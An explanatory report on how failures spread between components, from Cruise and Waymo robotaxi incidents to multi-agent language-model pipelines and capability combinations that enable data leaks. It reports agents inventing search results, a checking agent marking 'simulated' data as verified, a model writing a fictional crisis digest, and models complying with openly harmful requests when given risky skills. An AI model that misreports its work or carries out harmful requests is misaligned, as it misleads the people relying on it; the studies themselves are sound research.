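Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the dragging to a single component, the collision detection subsystem. This subsystem detects collisions and determines whether the car should pull over or stay still, based on factors such as where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

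Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the driverless software containing the component, and said that a car with the updated version would have stayed still. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again every 10 million to 100 million miles, but this depends on which collisions Cruise counted as similar. The recall describes the danger as arising when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. But Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that remote staff initially saw this pedestrian on the robotaxi's bonnet.

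Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together a timeline from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned. It shows that the collision detector had poor information to work with:

- 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software did not consider that possibility.
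- At 2.9 seconds the Nissan hit her, in view of the robotaxi's camera.
- At 2.0 seconds the robotaxi lost track of her. It recognised her again only intermittently, for the last time at 0.3 seconds.
- At 0.25 seconds the software ordered braking and steering, because something was occupying the road ahead.
- At impact, the body of the robotaxi blocked much of its lidar's view of her. The collision detector relied on tracking data from just before the impact, and identified a side collision.
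- 1.78 seconds after impact, the robotaxi stopped. It began to pull over one-twentieth of a second later.

Another component limited the injury almost by accident. As the woman's body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel began to spin. The software detected a problem with the motion and brought the car to a gradual stop 8.8 seconds after the first impact, still without recognising that someone was underneath. Without this stop, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

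Koopman argues that the software lacked an accurate picture of the scene after the collision. The camera had captured the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the tracker had lost her near the car, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither identified nor tracked them. A component that combined these facts could have inferred that she was probably under the car. Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every pedestrian and other vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.

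### Was Cruise's collision detector simply faulty?

The collision detector made an error, and Cruise's update would apparently have prevented this injury. But one of the commissioned investigations found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman says the design was inadequate for the situation. Whether the error counts as a component failure or an inadequate design depends on whether Cruise required the detector to identify every collision correctly.

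The error was so harmful because the car moved immediately. Suppose that waiting for a remote worker to look at the cameras does 1 unit of harm, because the car blocks a lane, and that driving off with a person underneath does 100,000 units. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. The software had just braked for an object that it treated as a possible pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, so the chance must have been much higher than that.

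Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been trying to avoid blocking traffic, because officials and the press had criticised the company for stranded robotaxis. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff despite such pressure.

Information was also lost between people working for Cruise. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, saw and heard what happened but recorded a "minor collision". The company's crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning.

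Most of the evidence about Cruise comes from the company itself. Koopman notes that the company's investigators interviewed no outsiders and heavily redacted parts of the technical report, and he advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

A later Waymo collision shows the safer sequence, in which a person is involved before the car moves again. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked, hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This was an easier case, because the student had got up and walked to the pavement.

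### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first detailed account, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

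In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests began to rise well above normal levels at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays. A summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, treats the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, which would be almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. The authority also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

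### How a queue can stop half a fleet

A company can share a few remote workers among many cars as long as the cars need help at different times. The following figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many cars it has per remote worker.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 workers, who each take half a minute to answer a request. Together, the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so about 13 arrive each minute and few cars wait long.

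Suppose each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving during a blackout. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the workers can answer. The queue grows until about half the cars are waiting. The 400 still driving then send 40 requests a minute, which the workers can just handle, and each request waits about ten minutes for an answer.

In this example, all the cars correctly request help, and the workers answer promptly once a request reaches them. The failure comes from assuming that the requests are independent, when a blackout affects all the cars at once. Assuming that missed detections are independent similarly makes a 99% accurate detector look much safer than it is.

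The order in which workers answer cars can matter too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that robotaxis were blocking one another. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that workers may have to free some cars before others, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car separately. Answering a car in the middle of a jam doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for a reply. Smith says it is speculation that the queue was poorly managed, and Waymo's account confirms only that there was a backlog.

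### Conflicting accounts of the blackout

The overload also affected Waymo's hotline for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city filed with the same commission, describes 31 calls that emergency dispatchers made to the hotline. The calls lasted more than two and a half hours in total, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after calling.

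City staff identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They consider this an undercount because staff were too busy to report everything. They also say the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

The backlog does not explain every incident. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage, and this car may have stopped for another reason, such as the fire.

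Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption did not look like a software failure in the cars, and called it an "operational management failure". That fits the backlog, but the cars' design also contributed. They waited for an answer wherever they had stopped, sometimes in an intersection. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as highly automated.

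Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also tell its cars that an area has lost power. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo manager said cars with this information need not contact a remote worker at dark traffic lights. In the invented example, halving the number of requests would bring them within what the workers can handle. But skipping these requests also removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers had been catching mistakes.

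Regulators had to press Waymo for basic figures. At a hearing on January 9, 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later, but told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. The city asked the commission to require more extensive emergency plans for larger fleets. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

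### Related cases in 2026

A remote worker can also give the wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

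Adding a person made the outcome worse here, because the car had already stopped. Waymo could have designed the system to weigh a "no" against the flashing lights, or to require a second opinion before passing. Such checks would take more of the remote workers' time, which was already short during the blackout. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

A month earlier, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars, after reports of its cars illegally passing school buses. The January incident shows why updating the car's software may not be enough, since the system can fail even if the car recognises the bus correctly, when someone else makes the final decision.

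Waymo's cars caused another jam after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Dozens got stuck in heavy traffic and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), wrote that manual overrides for emergency workers had reportedly not worked as designed. Emergency workers had moved some cars by hand as a last resort during the December blackout, but if the overrides failed in July, that option was unreliable too.

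Other failures look similar but may have different causes. Gioino (2026) reported that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That phrase could describe one broken server or an interaction between many components. It is not evidence that remote workers were overloaded. In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Those problems might come from a single component that handles construction zones badly.

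### Hindsight and famous cases

Knowing the outcome makes design choices look worse than they may have looked in advance. Uber's one-second delay probably prevented some needless emergency stops, which can cause rear-end collisions. Pulling over after a minor crash normally gets a car out of danger. Waymo's confirmation checks may have stopped some cars from entering unsafe intersections. Crash investigators record these choices when they cause harm but seldom count the times they help. Without both numbers, nobody can calculate whether a choice was good overall.

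After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The Tempe car had been doing about 45 mph. The result also reflects other software improvements, so it does not show that the delay had been unnecessary before the crash.

The earlier record gave little warning. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber. From these figures, a manager could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. Cruise estimated that its fault would cause one dangerous event per 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would also be unlikely to reveal it.

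Engineers can still plan for rare situations. According to Koopman, Cruise employees described the collision with phrases such as "insane hypothetical", and he argues that such judgements should not replace systematic safety engineering. Engineers could have asked what the car should do when it has hit something and cannot tell where the person is, without predicting that a Nissan would throw someone across a lane. Waymo's engineers could have asked what happens when all the cars in a neighbourhood need help at once, whatever the reason.

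Choosing famous cases also biases the evidence toward failures with serious consequences. These three became well known because someone was badly hurt or a city came to a standstill, and regulators then demanded records. If a planner ignores a detector's mistake and nothing happens, there is usually no public report. Three cases also can't show what share of self-driving car failures come from interfaces. To estimate that share, researchers would need a large sample of failures chosen without regard to their cause, including those in which a single component broke.

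## Do systems of language-model agents fail at the same points?

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses again. Systems of agents often fail at their interfaces, as robots and cars do. But agents leave a written record of most of what they pass on, so researchers can trace hundreds of failures instead of relying on a few famous crashes. In the most closely traced sample, most errors began as ordinary mistakes by a model, and the interfaces let them spread.

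### Why free text makes a loose interface

Suppose a user asks for a report on the history of a public library. A planner splits the job into steps, and a retriever searches a collection of documents for useful passages. One agent takes notes on the passages, calling tools such as a calculator when needed. A second agent turns the notes into a report, and a checker reads the report before the user does. The planner, the checker and both agents may run on the same language model with different prompts.

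According to one passage, construction began in 1962, but the first agent writes the note "the library opened in 1962". A database with a field for the opening date would at least reject a word such as "blue". A language model accepts any text and can write a fluent report from almost any notes, so a wrong note rarely causes a crash. If the checker receives only the report, it has nothing to compare the date with.

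*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains of this kind, in which each agent receives the previous agent's text without sources or a confidence score. According to *Maat* (2026), later agents may treat an earlier agent's output as settled and build on it, so an invented discount can lead to an incorrect invoice. The agents' errors are therefore not independent.

### Two silent failures

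Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a system that answered questions from a collection of documents. It ran for 11 days before anyone noticed that its F1 score had dropped from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 combines precision P, the share of returned items that are right, with recall R, the share of right items that the system returns:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Every component passed its health checks throughout the failure. A rebuild of the index, which stores a list of numbers for each document, had changed how the system scaled those numbers. As a result, irrelevant documents reached the language model, which gave confident wrong answers.

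For example, suppose the retriever sends the language model every document with a similarity score above 0.8. A relevant document scores 0.9 and an irrelevant one scores 0.5. If the rebuild doubles all the scores, they become 1.8 and 1.0, and the retriever sends both documents. The retriever and the language model both still respond quickly and without errors.

The second case comes from a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analyses 22 silent failures of this system, which Wu built and runs. In one, the evening news digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was that earlier jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but three layers of software removed it:

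1. An adapter wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, with the explanation inside.
2. A proxy passed on the error without reading what was inside.
3. The program that had made the request kept only the error number and its standard name.

Each layer handled the error in a reasonable way, but the owner received a message that gave no clue what to repair.

Language models can make such losses harder to notice. In another of Wu's cases, a faulty character made a request fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages where the next step expected notes. The language model had instructions to find patterns in the notes, so it wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although there was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

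The assistant also once stopped replying for 13 hours after an agent saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software reserved for control instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the model answered every message with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component removed from outgoing messages. Each part worked as its developers intended, as did the two blog plugins that used the same characters.

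The system had 4,286 unit tests, but people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output. This figure understates how much the tests catch, because Wu's collection leaves out the failures they caught early.

### Tracing 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of six systems, using two public collections. The larger collection holds 184 failed attempts to answer research questions. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, produced 58 of them. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles, produced the other 126. The smaller collection holds 19 records from several systems.

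The researchers excluded seven very long records and completed 96 of the rest before reaching their budget limit. They later dropped one because its final answer was correct. The selection was not random, but run lengths in the main sample match those in the full collection.

A separate Claude instance read each record in full and coded it by filling in 38 fields according to a written guide. It recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, the points where the system reused the wrong information (hops), and the step where the wrong answer became final or the run ended (the symptom).

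Errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and a median of five hops separated an error's origin from its symptom. Commonly, one agent held a false belief and sent it to another agent, which then acted on it.

In 75 of the 95 runs, the error began with a plain model mistake. In 40 of these, an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 25 it invented something, such as the result of a search it had never made, and in 10 it misread or dropped an observation. Only 15 errors began at an interface, eight in coordination between agents and seven in the connection to a tool. The remaining five began with a defective task description or a problem in the outside environment.

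In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. In 60 of these, no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

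These figures come only from failed runs, so they do not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. An agent that used the evidence to correct itself would probably have succeeded, and its run would have been excluded. This also makes it unsurprising that no response in the 95 runs fully removed an error.

The two main systems failed in different ways.

| | Magentic-One (29 runs) | CaptainAgent (59 runs) |
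|---|---|---|
| Error began as an invention | 7% | 39% |
| Error entered when the system set up the task | 0% | 20% |
| Record contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median distance from origin to symptom | 18 steps | 5 steps |
| Surrounding program supplied the final answer | 55% | 0% |

CaptainAgent's early failures were clear hand-over failures, because the manager gave its group a garbled or different task instead of the real question. Magentic-One often detected that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but the new plan kept the false assumption that had caused the loop.

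The last row reflects an interaction failure that earlier annotators had missed. The researchers searched all 58 Magentic-One records and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, ending the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browsed the web. This finding comes from a simple text search, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement.

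Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 successful and failed runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them. Agents often reused an early unsupported claim as if it were an established fact. Errors also appeared in 36.9% of the successful runs, so an error along the way does not always make the answer wrong.

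### Bug reports and research papers

Developers' bug reports contain a different mix of failures from research papers. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (October 2026), Li, Bahsoon and Chen used 65 types to classify 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 failures from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The shares of some types differ greatly between the two sources.

| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
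|---|---|---|
| External tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input had the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| Agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

One reason may be that a failed tool call often produces an error message that a developer can report, while a bad plan may only produce a disappointing answer. Li and colleagues warn that the figures reflect which failures are visible in each source, not how common each failure is.

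Mismatches between components were also common among the 385 faults that *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined from 40 open-source projects. Data in a form that another part did not expect caused 28.0% of the faults, and changes in outside software that a project relied on caused 21.9%. Most of these faults came from toolkits for building agents rather than finished applications.

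### Do annotators agree on the cause?

Li and colleagues asked whether each failure came from the agent, from something outside it, or from both. A second annotator then coded samples without seeing the first one's labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people choose between two equally common labels, they agree half the time by chance. If they agree on 85% of cases, κ is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Agreement on the source of the failure was κ = 0.71 for GitHub and 0.79 for research papers. Agreement on its exact type was 0.65 and 0.72, respectively. These values show fairly good agreement, but κ was only 0.3 to 0.4 in the first trial, before the researchers refined their guide.

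The scheme is poorly suited to counting interaction failures. Annotators used the label "both" only when both sides contributed materially or the evidence did not favour one, and they gave it to ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures. If an outside service changes its interface and then rejects an agent's request, annotators following the scheme attribute the failure to the service. An engineer could equally say that both components worked as designed but nobody had updated the connection between them.

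A language model agreed with the first annotator on the exact type of GitHub failures more closely than the second human did (κ = 0.81 versus 0.65). The comparison may favor the model because software that included a language model had suggested candidate labels, which the second human did not see.

People can also agree on a symptom without identifying its cause. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agreement on MAST, an earlier list of 14 failure modes, had a κ of 0.88. When Wang, Wen and colleagues applied that list, 44 runs received the label "incorrect verification". Sixteen of these had begun with a wrong decision, 16 with invented information, six with a corrupted hand-over, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A better checker might have caught all 44, but it would have had to check different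 things depending on the cause.

Wang, Wen and colleagues have no measure of agreement between humans on their own coding, but they compared the origins Claude identified with the "decisive" mistakes human annotators had marked in 88 runs. The two were at the same step in 45% of runs and within one step in 59%. Some difference is natural because a decisive mistake may come after the first error, but the split between 75 model mistakes and 15 interface failures is still only approximate.

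### Measuring what a hand-over loses

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the hand-over, much as crowdworkers' corrections to the image captioner changed one component at a time. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to a pipeline of four language-model calls. The first call lists the quantities and the question, later calls work on the solution, and the last gives the answer. In one version, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output. In the other, it also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same model, instructions and limit on output length, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of information lost in the hand-overs.

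With the small open model gemma-3-12B, a single call solved 79.5% of problems. The pipeline solved 55.5% when later calls were given the original problem and 15.0% when they were not. The missing problem therefore accounts for 40.5 of the 64.5 points lost by using the pipeline, and the other 24 must come from something else about splitting up the work.

Suppose the problem includes the sentence "Ann has 12 apples, and Ben has 3 fewer than twice as many." The first call could follow its instructions to list the quantities and produce "12, 3, 2; how many does Ben have?" That list omits how the quantities are related, so even a perfect solver in the next call could only guess between 2 × 12 − 3 = 21, which is correct, and 2 × (12 − 3) = 18.

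Bu and colleagues found a clear loss in 17 of the 20 models they tested on this set of problems. In a related three-call pipeline, asking the first call to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. Showing the original problem to the call after a lossy hand-over also helped. Showing it only to the call before the hand-over slightly lowered accuracy on these problems. All the models were fairly small, but newer ones had the same weakness, with gemma-4-12B losing 37 points.

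### Chains with a planner, an executor and a critic

More structure can also help when each agent can see the question, though the reason is harder to identify. In Barrak (2025), *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor uses that proposal to solve the question, and a critic gives the final answer. In unstructured chains, each agent passes on the question and its own answer. Structured chains also validate each output and pass it on in a fixed format. The table gives the share of correct answers on three sets of questions.

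| | Exams (AGIEval) | Programming (PythonIO) | Logic (LogiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 43.7% | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| Three GPT-4o, unstructured | 57.4% | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Three GPT-4o, structured | 77.2% | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| One Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 99.2% | 84.5% |
| Three Gemini, unstructured | 91.6% | 99.2% | 81.3% |
| Three Gemini, structured | 93.5% | 99.2% | 85.2% |

No unstructured chain did better than Gemini alone, and some did much worse. A chain of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, in that order, got 71.7% of the programming questions right. GPT-4o gave the final answer, and the chain's score was close to GPT-4o's score alone, so GPT-4o apparently discarded many right answers. But unstructured hand-overs sometimes helped, as three copies of GPT-4o did better than one on all three sets.

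Barrak credits the structured hand-over with gains of up to 36 points. The largest gain was on the programming questions, where three copies of Claude rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. However, about 96% of Claude's first answers in the structured chains were right before any hand-over, compared with 53.5% when it worked alone. Most of that gain must therefore have another cause, perhaps a better prompt. Later agents clearly helped GPT-4o on the exam questions, where about 60% of its first answers were right and the structured chain reached 77.2%.

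### One agent or several?

A team usually makes more language-model calls than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to limit total computation. Kim and colleagues did this when they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, running each model alone and in four kinds of team. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another. The table gives average success rates on five of the six tasks.

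| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings, and a third can combine the findings. In Minecraft, making an object often takes only a few steps in a fixed order. Teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the supplies, although a single agent could do both at once. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, working in a team made almost no difference.

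Kim and colleagues also report that teams whose agents work separately, without checking one another, amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplify them 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work poor coordination caused, based on the amount of text the agents produced, rather than how many more wrong answers they gave. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so no team could fail 17 times as often. Teams of separate agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often. The amplification figure did not help predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other differences between the teams.

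When Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same amount of text for reasoning, single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require several linked facts. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Suppose a second agent receives only a message M about a problem X, and produces an answer Y. Writing I for the information that two things share,

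I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M).

The second agent's answer cannot contain more information about the problem than the message it received. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. If that agent overlooks facts in a long text, a team may do better.

Teams may also look good because they give a model several attempts. *PACE* (2026) re-analyses earlier experiments to separate this effect from that of coordination. In one set of results, teams beat a single model's one attempt in 42% of comparisons, but beat its most common answer over several attempts in only 25%. The second baseline used the best reported scores, which favoured the single model. In another set, at similar cost, two kinds of team beat repeated answers by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points.

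The better design can also depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct. Splitting the work into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 but gave worse results with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

### When checking helps

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and concluded that adding steps or agents does not reliably make a system better. A checker needs evidence to check the output against. In the 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent checker with access to the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, but they did not rerun the systems with such a checker.

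Paul and Nandy report much larger effects. They found that interfaces with fixed data types, which monitors can check automatically, cut failures at boundaries by 92%. Checks on the meaning of messages caught 81% of silent failures between components. Their slides include neither uncertainty ranges nor the number of incidents behind each figure. They also conclude that such systems fail between components and not within them. This is hard to reconcile with their own categories, which include failures of the retriever and the language model.

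A message can pass every format check while its content gets worse. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, gave 60 consumer-complaint cases to a three-stage chain that made a decision, audited it and then dealt with any problem. When Rahman shortened the evidence, removed parts of it or added conflicting information, all three stages succeeded less often, although their outputs had the right format at least as often as before. Every readable audit reported that the evidence had deteriorated, but the last stage never recovered from the problem. The model itself filled in the fields that determined these scores, so the scores are not an independent assessment.

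Developers can identify in advance which agents are likely to pass errors on. Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) measured how individual agents responded to wrong information, then combined the measurements to predict how errors would affect the whole system. Across six designs and three models, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that left out the individual agents. The researchers also used the measurements to choose where to correct errors.

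## Can components that are each safe form an unsafe system?

Suppose an office assistant has one tool that opens private files and another that sends messages. Neither tool can leak a private file on its own, because the first cannot send anything to outsiders and the second cannot open private files. Together, they let the assistant send a private file to a stranger.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. It defines a safe component narrowly, as one that cannot reach any outcome on a list of forbidden outcomes.

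### Capabilities, rules and closure

A capability is anything a system can do or has available, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. A rule has one or more preconditions and one or more results. It applies only when all its preconditions are present, and the system then gains the results. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until none adds anything new. The set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

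Suppose the office assistant has three rules:

1. Opening private files gives it private text.
2. Sending messages gives it contact with outsiders.
3. Private text and contact with outsiders together make a leak possible.

Only the leak is forbidden. The table works out the closure for each tool alone and for both together.

| Step | File tool alone | Messaging tool alone | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
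| Start | Open files | Send messages | Open files, send messages |
| 1 | Add private text | Add contact with outsiders | Add private text and contact with outsiders |
| 2 | Nothing to add | Nothing to add | Add a leak |
| 3 | | | Nothing to add |
| Result | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

Spera's proof uses an even smaller case. One agent has only capability A, another has only B, and the single rule is that A and B together yield the forbidden F. Writing cl for closure,

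cl({A}) = {A}

cl({B}) = {B}

cl({A, B}) = {A, B, F}.

Neither agent can reach F alone, but together they can. One such case proves that safety, in this sense, is not compositional.

Safe agents can form an unsafe system only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any path to F would start from a single capability. Whichever agent held that capability could reach F alone, so it would not have been safe.

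Checking every pair of agents is not enough either. If an unsafe capability F requires capabilities A, B and C, and three agents hold one each, every pair is safe but the three together are not. But *Runaway Reaction* (2026), which studies add-ons for AI agents, also proves that if a combination is safe, each part is safe too, because removing capabilities cannot trigger a new rule.

Spera concedes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Researchers had long known of the same effect in formal logic and in models of concurrent processes, and security engineers have dealt for decades with attackers who combine harmless-looking privileges. Spera says the contribution is a precise version of it for AI agents, with methods for checking such agents. A provisional patent covers those methods, and Spera is affiliated with the company Minerva CQ, so there is a commercial interest in their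 use.

The methods assume that the rules are known. A computer can then quickly calculate the closure of any proposed combination. But someone first has to write the rules, such as the rule that private text and contact with outsiders together make a leak possible. If an assistant can create its own programs, a complete list of rules would be very hard to write. Spera leaves open how reliably software could learn the rules from records of past runs.

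The model also assumes that a system never loses a capability, so adding a part can never make an unsafe system safe. Engineers do add parts for that purpose, for example a filter that removes private text from outgoing messages. To represent the filter in the model, they would have to change rule 3 instead of adding a capability.

### How often does this happen?

Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use runs from two public collections and found that 383 of them (42.6%) contained a joint precondition, a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. The share was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. In the first collection, an automatic rule identified these steps, and two people who labelled a tenth of the runs by hand agreed well with each other (κ = 0.81).

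This figure does not measure how often combinations cause harm. In Spera's example of a travel assistant, booking a flight requires both a price comparison and a visa check. That is a joint precondition, but nobody wants to forbid the booking. The failure described by the theorem occurs only if the result is forbidden and the preconditions are split between components that are each safe. Harm occurs only if the system also uses the capability. Spera did not count how often any of these conditions were met.

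Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, come closer to measuring the risk. They describe Spera's theorem as proving that such failures can exist, without predicting how common they are. They studied 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons that give a coding assistant new instructions and scripts. A program searched each skill for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and compared what it found with ten forbidden combinations. The 651 skills that contained no forbidden combination on their own form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%) as containing one when combined.

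A person reviewed 200 of those flags, and the results imply that only 18.2% of flags pointed to a real risk. For the most common combination, reading files and sending data, only 2 of the 20 flags were real. If the same share held for pairs, about 4% of all pairs would be risky. The program was especially poor at recognising skills that read files, where its labels agreed with a language model's barely more often than chance. The reviewer could see the verdicts of two language models and never overruled them when they agreed, so the 18.2% may partly reflect the models' mistakes.

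Wang and colleagues then tested whether risky combinations changed what models did. They gave six models the same openly harmful request and varied only the skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The risky pair therefore did not make them more likely to comply. Compliance depended much more on the model. In a separate test with risky pairs installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the whole request in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

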